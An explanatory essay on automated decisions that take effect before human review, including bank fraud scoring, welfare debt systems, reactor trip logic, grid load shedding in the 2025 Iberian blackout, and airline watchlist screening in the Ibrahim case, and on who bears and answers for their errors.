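# Automated decisions that act on people without human review, and their political consequences

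## What makes a decision automatic

A decision is automatic when a system makes it and carries it out before any person has examined the individual case. Engineers have relied on such systems for decades to shut down reactors and disconnect overloaded power lines. Banks, border agencies, welfare offices and online platforms now apply them to people. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) lists fraud-detection software that freezes bank accounts, moderation tools that suspend users, management platforms that change workers' schedules or pay, and benefits systems that approve or deny social services. Most political argument about these systems is about who notices their mistakes, who has to explain them and who bears the consequences.

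In each of the following cases, a system's decision takes effect without a person reviewing it first. When the pressure in a nuclear power station's cooling circuit falls below a limit, the protection system cuts the current to the magnets that hold the control rods above the core. The rods drop, the chain reaction stops, and the operators find out from their displays. When a customer presents her card at a supermarket checkout, her bank's software scores the purchase against her past spending and refuses it. A traveller checking in online cannot print a boarding pass because his name and date of birth resemble an entry on a government watch list, and a message on the screen directs him to the airport desk.

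In all three cases the action comes first, though a person may check it afterwards: engineers study the reactor trip, a bank employee takes the customer's call, an agent at the desk checks the traveller's passport. This check counts as human review only if the person has the information, time and authority to change the outcome.

### Deciding and carrying out

Institutions usually have different people decide a case and carry out the decision, as when a judge passes sentence and a prison holds the prisoner. An automatic system does both at once, which makes them easy to confuse. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues separate "decisional" from "implementation" capabilities, yet even they describe the frozen bank account in two ways. In one passage the bank freezes it in response to the software, so somebody there could have refused. In another, the software freezes it without giving anyone at the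 bank that chance.

Some privacy specialists deny that software applying a fixed rule decides anything. Kiril Kalev and Danica Vranjanin, writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, give the example of a website that accepts only American credit cards. The site turns away a European card without any person taking part, but the owner chose long before to accept only American ones, so on their view the machine merely executes that choice. They push the point to absurdity with an email service that rejects a wrong password, which nobody would call a decision about the user. An employer's filter that drops applicants with less than three years' experience belongs in the same class, they argue, provided that the manager set the condition, the advertisement stated it and anyone can trace the logic like a flowchart. Software that judges candidates by body language or tone of voice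 does not belong there, because it leaves room for judgement by the tool. Much hangs on the label: Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, would not reach mere execution. (Kalev is director of privacy at Paysafe, a payments company, so for him the question is a practical one.)

The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* draws on the legal scholar Danielle Citron, who observed that written policies are often vague and that programmers fill the gaps with their own judgements when they turn the policies into code. For example, if an employer's filter requires "three years' experience", somebody has to decide whether that includes part-time work, or three years with a long illness in the middle. Somebody also has to set the threshold at which the filter rejects an applicant, choose which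 records count as evidence, and decide what happens to applications with the dates left blank. The manager may not have thought about any of these choices, but each affects who is accepted or rejected.

Statutes are harder to turn into code than job advertisements. Chesterman (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy*, accepts that a law of the form "if A and B, then C" may be easy to put into software, but few laws are that simple. His example is Robodebt, the Australian programme that from 2015 calculated and collected supposed overpayments of welfare. It applied its rules systematically, but the rules left out parts of the law. Whoever writes such rules takes over some of the discretion that officials once had. The political scientists Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis call this shift system-level bureaucracy.

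An Australian tax case shows another weakness in the idea that a machine merely executes a human decision, since there may be no human decision to execute. In 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest, and he asked the office to waive the interest. An official typed some details into a template. The computer produced a letter, which the official did not read before it went out, stating that the office would accept A$839,115.43, inclusive of interest. Pintarich borrowed the money and paid. As *‘It is a bad look’* recounts, the office wrote again in May 2016 that the first letter had been "issued in error" and that he had 14 days to pay some A$361,000 more.

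Pintarich sued the tax office and lost. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges accepted his reading of the office's letter, but two held that the office had made no decision to waive the interest because no official had reached a conclusion on his request. Justice Kerr dissented, writing that whole decisions can now occur "independently of human mental input". He would have asked instead whether the office had acted within its normal practices and whether people outside it would take the result for a decision. The majority thought such a situation would seldom arise, but Kerr doubted this because human and automated work now depend so much on each other.

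An official started the process that produced the letter, so this decision was not fully automatic. But the majority's reasoning could apply beyond this case. If a decision requires a mental process, an agency might disown what its computer sends out, and a citizen might have no legal decision to challenge. *Deliberation and automation*, a journal article on the case, argues for a flexible, modern interpretation of the Australian statute on judicial review. Legislatures can also settle the matter directly. Justice Kerr pointed to Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011, which allows computer programs to make decisions that count as the agency's own.

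Kalev and Vranjanin rightly say that a company that automates a rule remains responsible for the choice, which defenders of automated systems sometimes forget. But their argument doesn't show that a person looked at the case. The website's owner made a decision about European cards in general, not about this customer. The lack of individual review hardly matters when a password is wrong, because no further fact about the user would change the answer, but it matters a great deal when such facts exist.

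### Rules, lists and scores

The reactor, the boarding pass and the card also illustrate three different ways for a system to reach its result.

The reactor shuts down if the pressure is below the limit, a fixed rule that people wrote and can read. Fixed rules are consistent, but they can go wrong when a case involves a fact that nobody foresaw. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes a computerised assessment of sick people who had applied for a state-paid caregiver. One field asked about foot problems, and the assessor recorded that one applicant had none, because the applicant was an amputee. A caseworker with discretion, meaning room to choose how or whether a rule applies, would have seen at once what the form left out.

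A traveller's boarding pass depends on a check against a list. An official has already judged who should not fly or should face extra checks, and the software only determines whether this traveller is one of those people. Requiring an exact match can let a listed person through if his name is spelled differently, while allowing near matches can stop other people with the same or similar names.

For the card, a statistical model turns many facts about the payment into a score, and the bank refuses payments whose score exceeds a threshold. The model inferred the rule for calculating the score from past cases; nobody wrote it. Some models learn to imitate human judgement, such as software that grades essays as teachers would, while others learn to predict an outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay. Models also reproduce the habits reflected in past cases. Chesterman cites a résumé-screening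 program that Amazon trained on ten years of data and shut down after its programmers discovered that it rated women's applications lower than men's. The claim that a machine only executes a human decision is weakest for scores, although a person still chose the threshold.

### Two kinds of error

A false positive occurs when the system acts but should not have, such as when it refuses a genuine payment. A false negative occurs when the system should have acted but did not, such as when it lets a fraud through. Suppose a bank scores 10,000 payments from 0 to 100, and 100 of them are frauds. The figures below are invented, but any score that imperfectly separates fraud from honest spending will produce the same pattern.

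| The bank refuses payments that score above | Genuine payments refused (false positives) | Frauds let through (false negatives) | Share of refusals that hit a genuine payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 70 | 300 | 20 | 79% |
| 50 | 900 | 5 | 90% |

Lowering the threshold catches more fraud but turns away more honest customers. At the lowest setting, the bank stops 95 out of 100 frauds, but nine in ten of the payments it refuses are genuine, because genuine payments outnumber frauds by 99 to 1. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, but a better model could reduce both.

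As the threshold falls, each additional fraud stopped comes with more wrong refusals. Lowering it from 90 to 70 stops 30 more frauds but wrongly refuses 250 more payments, about eight for each fraud. Lowering it from 70 to 50 stops another 15 frauds but wrongly refuses another 600 payments, or forty for each fraud. A threshold of 50 therefore makes sense only if one missed fraud does more harm than forty wrong refusals. In general, if a false positive does harm *a* and a false negative does harm *b*, a system meant to minimize total harm should act whenever the probability that action is warranted exceeds *a* / (*a* + *b*). If a missed fraud does forty times as much harm as a wrong refusal, the system should refuse any payment with more than a 1 in 41 chance of being fraudulent. For a reactor, *b* is so large that engineers accept many needless shutdowns.

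The formula does not determine whose harms are counted. A bank that considers only its own losses will give full weight to a missed fraud and almost none to the customer's embarrassment.

The same trade-off lay behind a death in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, which Chesterman describes. A self-driving Uber test car struck Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The software had determined 1.3 seconds before the impact that the car needed to brake hard, but Uber had disabled emergency braking to reduce the potential for "erratic vehicle behavior". This meant fewer needless stops, but Uber then relied on the safety driver to brake in an emergency, and the system had no function to alert her.

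### Defaults

The harm from a false positive depends partly on the default, which is what happens if the person does nothing. When a card payment is wrongly refused, the payment fails and the customer uses another card. A mistaken welfare debt can do more harm. Chesterman reports that Robodebt wrongly served notices on around one person in five. At that error rate, an agency that sends 1,000 notices gets 200 wrong. The same software could operate under either of two defaults. If a notice lapses unless an official confirms it, the 200 errors make work for the agency. If a notice stands unless the recipient objects, anyone among the 200 who has moved house, is ill, or cannot find a payslip from six years ago owes the money.

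### Where human review falls

Engineers describe the division of work between people and machines with a ten-level scale that goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on the remote control of undersea vehicles. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers options, at level 3 it offers fewer, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person stops it in time. From level 7 upwards the computer acts first. At level 7 it always informs the person afterwards, at level 8 it does so only on request, and at level 9 only if its program calls for it. At level 10 it acts without reference to anyone.

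In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divide the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each to a different degree. Software that ranks suspicious payments for a bank's staff automates most of the gathering and analysis but little of the choice or the action. Software that also refuses the payments is highly automated in all four functions.

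At level 5 and below, human review comes before the action. Level 6 allows a limited time for review before the system acts, which may be days or a fraction of a second. From level 7 up, review can come only after the action, and at the top of the scale nothing in the design prompts it. Chesterman uses broader terms common in writing on AI: a human "in the loop" makes the decision with the computer's help, one "over the loop" watches and can intervene, and one "out of the loop" does little or nothing.

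Both vocabularies describe the operator and leave out the person the decision affects. The refused customer appears nowhere on the ten-level scale, although in practice review often begins with her complaint. If she pays with another card and doesn't complain, the bank's staff may never learn that the refusal was a mistake. Engineers investigate a reactor trip whether or not anyone complains. Reactor operators also have a switch to shut the reactor down themselves, so they keep some control despite the high level of automation, which a single scale obscures.

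### Five questions

A reactor trip and a welfare debt have little in common as technology. Five questions make them comparable.

1. Who sets the threshold? It may be a regulator in a public document, or a company's fraud team that changes it on a Tuesday afternoon.
2. Who bears the errors? The party that chooses between false positives and false negatives may suffer from only one of them.
3. What happens by default, if the affected person does nothing?
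4. How fast can someone undo an error? A second attempt at a payment takes a minute. Pintarich waited well over a year to learn that the tax office regarded its letter as a mistake, and by then he had borrowed on the strength of it.
5. Who must answer for the decision, in the sense of having to explain it to a body that can impose consequences?

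## Reactor shutdown and automatic power cuts

Some faults in a nuclear reactor develop within seconds, before a control-room crew could diagnose them and agree on a response, so the protection system acts automatically. Power grids can also fail too quickly for operators to respond, so relays disconnect whole districts when the grid is close to collapse. Engineers set the thresholds for both systems in advance, and few people object to either in ordinary times. But while a needless reactor shutdown mainly costs the plant's owner money, an automatic power cut leaves customers who had no part in the fault without electricity.

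### From the sensor to the control rods

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, describes such a system in its training manuals. The NRC's *Reactor Protection System* (2008) covers plants designed by Combustion Engineering, including Calvert Cliffs in Maryland. Ten conditions can trip these reactors, which means shutting them down at once. They include excessive power, low coolant flow and low water in the steam generators, where heat from the reactor boils water for the turbine.

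The plant measures each quantity in four separate channels, each with its own sensor and power supply. In every channel, an electronic switch compares the reading with a threshold called the setpoint. While the reading stays on the safe side, the switch keeps current flowing through a group of relays. When the reading reaches the setpoint, the current stops and the relays open, which trips the channel. Six logic circuits, one for each possible pair of channels, detect whether both channels in the pair have tripped. If both have, circuit breakers cut the current to the magnets that hold up the control rods, and the rods drop.

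Both channels have to trip on the same measurement. The manual gives the example of a steam leak inside the containment building, the sealed structure around the reactor. Channel A registers high pressure in the building, then channel C registers low pressure in the steam generator, but the reactor keeps running. The breakers open only when channel D also registers low pressure in the steam generator. The rule slightly delays the shutdown in a real leak, but it prevents two faulty sensors that measure different things from shutting down the plant.

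The rods stay up only while current flows, so a total loss of power shuts the reactor down. A system that needed electricity to shut the reactor down would leave it unprotected in a blackout. Losing just one of the four power supplies neither causes a shutdown nor prevents one.

The setpoint of the overpower trip stays about ten percentage points above the reactor's current power, up to a maximum of 106.5% of full power. Suppose the reactor is running at 20% with the setpoint at 30%, and the crew wants to go to full power. An alarm sounds at 26%, and an operator presses four buttons, one for each channel, to raise the setpoint to 40%. The alarm sounds again at 36%, and these steps repeat until the setpoint reaches its maximum. An operator must act each time to relax the protection, but the setpoint comes down automatically when power falls.

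### Why there are four channels

With a single channel, one failed sensor would leave the reactor without that protection. With two channels, either of which could trip the reactor, a fault in one could cause a needless shutdown. Requiring two channels out of three to agree before a shutdown guards against both problems, and requiring two out of four does so even when one channel is out of service.

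Assume, for illustration, that each channel has a 1% chance of failing to respond when it should and a 1% chance of tripping when it shouldn't, and that the channels fail independently.

| Channels that must trip | Chance of a missed shutdown | Chance of a needless shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| One of one | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| One of two | 0.0001 | 0.0199 |
| Two of three | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| Two of four | 0.000004 | 0.0006 |

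Under the two-of-four rule, the system misses a needed shutdown only if at least three of the four channels fail to respond. If each fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of this is 4*p*³(1 − *p*) + *p*⁴, or about 0.000004 when *p* = 0.01. A needless shutdown takes at least two false signals. If each channel independently gives a false signal with the same probability *p*, the chance of a needless shutdown is 6*p*²(1 − *p*)² + 4*p*³(1 − *p*) + *p*⁴, or about 0.0006.

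Adding channels, unlike changing the threshold, can reduce both kinds of error, because each channel supplies a new measurement. Compared with a single channel, a two-of-four system makes missed shutdowns about 2,500 times rarer and needless ones about 17 times rarer. Going from three channels to four doubles the chance of a needless shutdown but makes a missed one 75 times less likely, which is a worthwhile tradeoff if a missed shutdown could melt the core.

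According to the NRC manual, a fourth channel also helps when technicians test the channels while the reactor is running. In a two-of-three system, they put the channel under test into its tripped state, so one false signal from either of the others shuts down the plant. With four channels, they can bypass one and still have two-of-three protection. The plant provides only one bypass key for each kind of trip, so staff cannot bypass two channels for the same measurement.

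### Salem and the problem of shared causes

All these figures depend on the channels failing independently. Suppose that one time in a thousand, something such as a faulty calibration instrument used on every sensor disables all four channels together. The chance of a missed shutdown then rises about 250-fold, from 0.000004 to about 0.001, and adding a fifth or sixth channel would hardly reduce it.

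In February 1983 a shared cause disabled both trip breakers on Unit 1, a Westinghouse reactor at the Salem nuclear station in New Jersey. The breakers were in series, so opening either one would have dropped the control rods. On 25 February the water in a steam generator fell too low and the protection system correctly sent a signal to trip, but neither breaker opened. Operators shut the reactor down by hand about half a minute later. Investigators then discovered that the breakers had also failed three days earlier. Nobody had noticed because the operators had tripped the reactor by hand at almost the same moment as the automatic signal.

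Poor maintenance had left the undervoltage device sticking in both breakers. This device should open the breaker when its current stops. The operators' switch worked because it also sent current to another coil, the shunt trip, which forced the breakers open. After Salem, the NRC required the automatic signal to use the shunt trip as well. The *Westinghouse RPS System Description*, a technical account of these reactors' protection systems, shows that either coil can now open the breaker.

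In 1984 the NRC also required plants to install equipment that works independently of the normal trip system. At Calvert Cliffs, four pressure instruments can now cut the rods' power supply at a point before the breakers. A risk analysis of that plant, summarised in the NRC manual, attributed a third of the estimated frequency of core melt to events in which the reactor should trip and doesn't. In the most important of these events, the breakers fail. The analysis also estimated that core melt would be more than 11,000 times as frequent if the protection system never worked. It probably overstates the danger, because it didn't account for operators tripping the reactor by hand, as they did at Salem.

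### Three Mile Island and the limits on overriding

Although Salem is a good argument for a manual shutdown switch, the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania four years earlier is a reason to limit what else operators may do. On 28 March 1979 the plant's Unit 2 reactor tripped automatically, as it should have. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape, while a light on the control panel led the operators to believe that the valve had closed. Emergency pumps started automatically to replace the lost water, but the operators reduced the flow because a gauge showed a high water level in the pressurizer, the vessel that regulates the cooling system's pressure. They had been trained not to let it fill completely.

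The worry was reasonable in itself. Westinghouse reactors have an automatic trip for high water in the pressurizer, and the *Westinghouse RPS System Description* lists the same purpose for it. But at Three Mile Island the gauge didn't reliably show how much water covered the core, because steam forming elsewhere in the system had pushed water up into the pressurizer. The operators had the authority and enough time to change the outcome, but they misunderstood the plant's condition, and about half the core melted.

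After the accident, the NRC told plants to instruct their operators not to override automatic safety equipment unless leaving it running would make the plant unsafe. Operators have even less room to intervene in a reactor trip, because they cannot stop the rods once they have started to fall, and restarting the reactor takes a separate decision. They can shut a reactor down on their own judgement, but they have little freedom to keep one running when the protection system acts to shut it down.

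The newest American rules reduce the operator's role further. In March 2026, the NRC finished Part 53, a new licensing framework for advanced reactors, as Nuclear News reported in *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). The framework recognises "self-reliant-mitigation facilities", which the law firm Perkins Coie describes as plants whose designs meet the safety criteria without relying on human action to control an accident. Their operators work under a general licence, whereas the NRC has traditionally licensed each operator individually. In *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026), the law firm Orrick likewise describes the general licence as available to plants that don't need people for their core safety functions.

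The plants still have operators, but the safety case no longer depends on them. This design makes sense if the designers have foreseen the faults that matter, and an operator error like the one at Three Mile Island would then do less harm. But Salem's designers had not foreseen that two breakers could stick for the same reason.

### Public controls on the reactor

The owner of a reactor bears most of the cost of a needless shutdown, in lost electricity sales, while people living nearby would suffer much of the harm from a missed one. An owner free to choose the setpoint would be tempted to put it too high, but American owners don't have that freedom. The NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual* (2009) explains that the owner's safety analysis establishes the operating limits, the plant includes them in its technical specifications, and the NRC attaches these to the operating licence.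 To change such a limit, an owner must apply for a licence amendment, and members of the public can ask for a hearing.

The specifications also require staff to test the system by comparing the four readings of each quantity, feeding artificial signals into each channel until it trips, and opening some of the breakers while others keep the reactor running. At Westinghouse plants, an alarm alerts the control room if a technician does the steps in the wrong order.

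Trips are also public. When the protection system shuts down a running reactor, the owner must notify the NRC within four hours and submit a written report within 60 days, and the NRC publishes both. It also counts unplanned trips, and a plant with more than three in 7,000 hours of operation (most of a year) is likely to get extra inspections. American reactors tripped several times a year on average in the early 1980s, and the average has since dropped below one. The reports probably helped, since each needless trip points to a fixable fault in a component or procedure. Owners also had a strong commercial reason to avoid shutdowns.

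### Disconnecting customers to save the grid

The large generators on a grid turn in step, and their speed determines the grid's frequency, which in Europe is normally 50 hertz (cycles per second). When customers draw more power than the generators supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. If it falls far enough, power stations disconnect to prevent damage to their equipment, which makes the shortage worse.

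Automatic load shedding interrupts this spiral by reducing demand. Relays in substations measure the frequency and disconnect blocks of customers in stages, without anyone in a control room approving the cut. According to *Spain’s Historic Blackout Blamed On Poor Voltage Control* (2025), a news analysis, European relays act at 49.0, 48.8, 48.6, 48.4, 48.2 and 48.0 hertz.

People choose the blocks long beforehand. Under EU rules from 2017, each national transmission operator, which runs the high-voltage grid, draws up a defence plan, and local network companies carry it out on their own lines. The stages together cover a little under half of national demand. The plan lists high-priority users, and the national regulator approves the list. Ordinary households have no comparable protection, and few probably know which stage they belong to.

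Load shedding disconnects households that have done nothing wrong. The justification is that cutting power to some districts for an hour is better than letting a whole country lose it for most of a day, and load shedding has sometimes prevented the larger blackout. On 4 November 2006 a German company switched off a line across the River Ems to let a cruise ship pass, and the European grid broke into three parts. In the west, relays and operators cut off more than 15 million households, the frequency recovered, and operators restored normal supply within about two hours.

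Load shedding can also be insufficient. In July 2025 a broken wire set off a series of disconnections that isolated part of the Czech grid, which collapsed immediately. In *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026), ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, summarises an expert panel's finding that the relays could not make up the large gap between generation and demand.

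### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

The trouble in Spain and Portugal began with voltage, which on a high-voltage grid depends on reactive power. This is power that moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power holds the voltage down, while lightly loaded lines produce it and push the voltage up.

In the half-hour before the blackout, the grid had two episodes of oscillation. Operators damped them by reducing exports to France and, according to *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026), by connecting 11 more lines in Spain. Both measures raised the voltage, but it stayed within the permitted range at the time, according to *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), ENTSO-E's presentation of the official inquiry's findings.

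At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation. Nineteen seconds later the grid lost 727 megawatts near Badajoz, and almost immediately another 928 megawatts across several provinces. These plants had been absorbing reactive power, so each disconnection raised the voltage at the plants still connected.

Much of this was automatic too. Power plants have relays that disconnect them when the voltage gets high enough to damage equipment. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the panel found some owners had set these relays to trip at a lower voltage than the rules required, or without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Such a disconnection is a false positive that protects one plant's equipment but harms everyone else on the grid. It also makes the next disconnection more likely, so the relays, like Salem's breakers,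 were not independent of one another. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* notes that the panel could not establish the cause of most of the trips in the final seconds, so it is uncertain how many of the losses happened this way.

Meanwhile, some equipment that could have lowered the voltage was disconnected. Spanish operators use shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power and are unrelated to nuclear reactors, and switch them by hand. At 12:32 they had about 58% of the available capacity connected. They had disconnected some of the coils during the oscillations, when the voltage was low, and had no time to reconnect them. The panel recommended automatic switching. The grid had too little automation in this respect, and heise's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* opens with that point.

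By 12:33:19 Spain and Portugal were losing synchronism with the rest of the European grid and the frequency was dropping. All six stages of load shedding operated in less than 1.5 seconds. According to an extract from the final report in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), the Spanish scheme disconnected pumps and blocks of customers on the local networks, and in Portugal industrial consumers also lost power. The load shedding did not stop the collapse, and the alternating-current lines to France opened at 12:33:21. The last link to the rest of Europe failed three seconds later.

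The panel concluded that the load-shedding relays had worked as designed. They measured the frequency correctly and acted at the right thresholds, but the planners had designed them for a shortage of generation, and the underlying problem was excessive voltage. The relays acted when their rule called for it, but the action was wrong, so the failure was neither a false positive nor a false negative. Similarly, the official scale for grid incidents did not count Spain's excessive voltage as a violation, because it stayed more than 10% above its nominal value for only 16 seconds and the scale requires more than 30.

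Load shedding may have sped up the collapse, since disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines, which raises the voltage. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025), a simulation study, supports this. In the simulation, the six stages of shedding cut 6.6 gigawatts of demand in half a second, the voltage at the plants rose to 31% above nominal, and most of the remaining generation disconnected. But the model reproduces the day only roughly, and its voltage rises more slowly than the real voltage did. Shedding is also very unlikely to have caused the blackout, because the peninsula was already losing synchronism with the rest of the European grid when shedding began.

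When the relays disconnect a neighbourhood, they also disconnect its rooftop solar. On a sunny day some neighbourhoods produce more power than they use, so cutting them off makes the shortage worse. The panel suggested relays that leave a line connected while it is feeding power into the grid.

### The dispute over blame

More than 50 million people lost power, some for up to 16 hours. The Spanish government published findings in June 2025 that included a miscalculation by Red Eléctrica, the company that runs the transmission grid. According to Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain*, the company denied the miscalculation and pointed to power plants that had disconnected while the voltage was within legal limits. Red Eléctrica (2025) maintained that load shedding on the transmission grid had worked correctly, but said it lacked the information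 to judge the shedding on local networks.

The company and the plant owners could both have followed the rules and still caused a blackout. Spanish regulations allowed the voltage on the main grid to reach 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 under the harmonised European range. Power plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. These two limits were at most 5 kilovolts apart, so a voltage within the rules could lead directly to disconnections that the rules also allowed. Whoever set and approved the limits is therefore partly responsible.

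The political argument was mostly about energy sources. Maturana and Blackburn (2026) reported for Euronews that the blackout raised doubts about Spain's reliance on renewables and its plan to close its nuclear plants, while the government denied that either had made the grid vulnerable. Renewable plants contributed to the blackout because, under Spanish rules, most did not adjust their reactive power when the voltage changed. Several large conventional generators also did not meet their voltage-control obligations.

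In the panel's simulations, more inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning machines, would not have kept the peninsula synchronised with the European grid. This counts against an explanation that critics of renewables often stress. More conventional plants might still have helped by controlling the voltage. *Reassessing Clean Power 2030 Pathway Using Real Time Records* (2026) summarises an analysis by the engineer Bialek, who lists the unusually small number of such plants available that day among the causes. The panel's simulations also indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

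ENTSO-E stated that the panel's report did not assign liability and left that to the national authorities. Experts from unaffected grid operators in Austria and Hungary led the panel, but its 49 members included people from Red Eléctrica and the Spanish regulator, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*. Red Eléctrica again denied any wrongdoing after the final report appeared in March 2026, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*.

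When an American reactor fails to trip, one company holds the licence and must explain the failure to one regulator. In Spain, control of the relevant thresholds was split among the grid operator, the regulator, many plant owners and the makers of rooftop solar equipment, and no one had checked how the thresholds would work together. The panel recommended that grid operators verify the protection settings of power plants and investigate unexpected disconnections on ordinary days, before they combine to cause a blackout. Power Magazine notes that the panel's recommendations are voluntary and that it has no mandate to monitor whether anyone follows them.

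## Airport and border screening

Airport and border systems pick out individuals, usually by comparing what a traveller has told an airline or embassy with a government's records. The software may confuse an innocent traveller with someone on a list, or it may correctly match a traveller whom an official should never have listed. A clerk who looks at a passport can help clear up a mistaken identity in minutes, but a mistaken listing can last for years, partly because governments keep the lists secret.

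### A booking in Secure Flight

Suppose a woman books a flight from Chicago to Denver. The airline asks for her full name, date of birth and gender, which must match her identity document. According to United's customer page *Secure Flight*, she can also add a Known Traveler Number, which identifies people approved for faster screening, or a redress number, which helps distinguish her from someone on a watchlist. About 72 hours before departure, the airline sends these details to the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the agency that runs American airport checkpoints.

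Airlines once checked passengers themselves against two parts of the government's terrorist watchlist, the Selectee List and the No Fly List. TSA took over the checks with the rule that created Secure Flight (TSA 2008), and it sends the airline one of three results for each passenger. If the passenger is cleared, the airline can print a boarding pass. If she matches the Selectee List, she can fly after a more thorough search. If she appears to match the No Fly List, the result is "inhibited" and the airline cannot give her a boarding pass.

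The Secure Flight programme now also identifies passengers who need less screening. According to PolicyRisk's *TSA Tweaks Passenger Info Grab for Secure Flights*, federal and non-federal bodies supply lists of low-risk people, and TSA uses these lists to choose passengers for its faster PreCheck lanes.

No person reviews most bookings. When a passenger's details come close to an entry on the list, a TSA analyst compares the two records and tries to rule out a match, often before the passenger checks in. If the analyst cannot rule one out, or has not finished, the airline must ask the passenger for identification, under the regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile, a website of customs and transport rules. Airline staff pass on what the document shows, and the analyst checks again. If the match still stands, TSA consults the Terrorist Screening Center, the FBI-run office that keeps the watchlist.

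An inhibited result is an automatic decision only when it takes effect before an analyst has examined the match. Whether or not an analyst has examined it, the passenger cannot board unless TSA clears them. The check-in clerk can supply information but has no authority to change the result.

A TSA official told Federal News Network that the agency clears more than 99% of travellers who provide all the requested data. American checkpoints handle about 2.5 million passengers a day, so up to 25,000 people a day could be left uncleared. The figure also doesn't separate genuine matches from mistakes. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found in 2014 that TSA lacked timely and reliable information on all the matching errors it knew about.

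The government may also be using Secure Flight for immigration enforcement. Papers, Please! infers in *Has the TSA added immigration enforcement to “Secure Flight”?* that TSA may have added immigration orders to the programme's rules, based on three airport arrests within about a month. Three arrests are weak evidence for a change in the software. The New York Times reported in December 2025 that TSA was sending passenger names to the immigration authorities, who compared them with their own records. That would explain such arrests without any change to the boarding-pass results.

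### What redress can correct

A traveller who repeatedly has trouble at screening can apply to the Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program. If she has been mistaken for someone with a similar name, the department can issue her a redress number and add her to a list of cleared people. Secure Flight also checks later bookings against this list. This is a reasonable remedy for mistaken identity, but the traveller must start the process herself and quote the number whenever she books.

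The programme is less useful to someone whose name is on the list. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's findings in *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security* (2014), staff at the Terrorist Screening Center check whether the traveller is the listed person, whether she should stay in the database, and whether she meets the further criteria for the No Fly or Selectee lists. They work from existing records and do no new fieldwork. They may ask the agency that nominated her for more information but don't have to, so they may not catch an error in the original record.

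Agencies do not notify people when they put them on a watchlist, and for years the government did not tell those who requested redress whether they were listed. After a federal court in Oregon found this procedure unconstitutional in 2014, the government changed it for US citizens and permanent residents. Those who have been unable to board can now learn whether they are on the No Fly List and may receive an unclassified summary of the reasons, but foreign travellers still receive neither the confirmation nor the summary.

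### Ibrahim and the wrong boxes

Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, waited almost nine years to learn how she had been put on the No Fly List. In November 2004 Kevin Kelley, an FBI agent in San Jose, filled in a form to nominate her to several watchlists. The form, reproduced in the Ninth Circuit's *Ibrahim v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2019), listed six databases, and Kelley was supposed to tick those that should *not* include her. Instead he ticked the four he wanted and left the No Fly List and a border inspection database blank, so he put her on the two lists he meant to keep her off. If he had ticked nothing, the screening centre would by default have added her to every appropriate database.

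On 2 January 2005 Ibrahim arrived at San Francisco airport with her 14-year-old daughter. She needed a wheelchair because she was recovering from surgery. Airline staff found her name on the list and called the police, who handcuffed her and held her for about two hours. Secure Flight did not yet exist, but the airline already had to refuse anyone on the list. The screening centre quickly determined that she did not belong on the list, and she flew to a conference in Hawaii the next day.

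After Ibrahim was taken off the No Fly List, her student visa was still among a stack that the State Department planned to revoke because of entries in the FBI's files. An official wrote that the entries contained almost no damaging information, but that his office had no time to ask each agent why he had opened an investigation, so it would treat the existence of an investigation as sufficient. A colleague explained that the idea was to "revoke first and resolve the issues later". When Ibrahim tried to return to Stanford in March 2005, she could not board the plane.

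She asked for redress that month. In a letter dated almost a year later, TSA replied that it had made any corrections that were warranted, but did not tell her whether she had ever been on a list. The government took her out of the central database in September 2006, put her back in March 2007, removed her in May, and restored her in October 2009 under a secret exception to its own standard. When she applied for a visa in 2009 to attend her lawsuit, a consular officer refused it and wrote "(Terrorist)" on the form.

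Ibrahim had sued in January 2006. Government lawyers contested her right to sue, invoked state secrets and made more than 200 objections and instructions not to answer during depositions, the sworn interviews before trial. In May 2013 they acknowledged that the No Fly listing was a mistake but did not explain it. Kelley learned that he had filled in the form wrongly only when her lawyers questioned him that September. At trial in December, the government conceded that she had never been a threat to national security.

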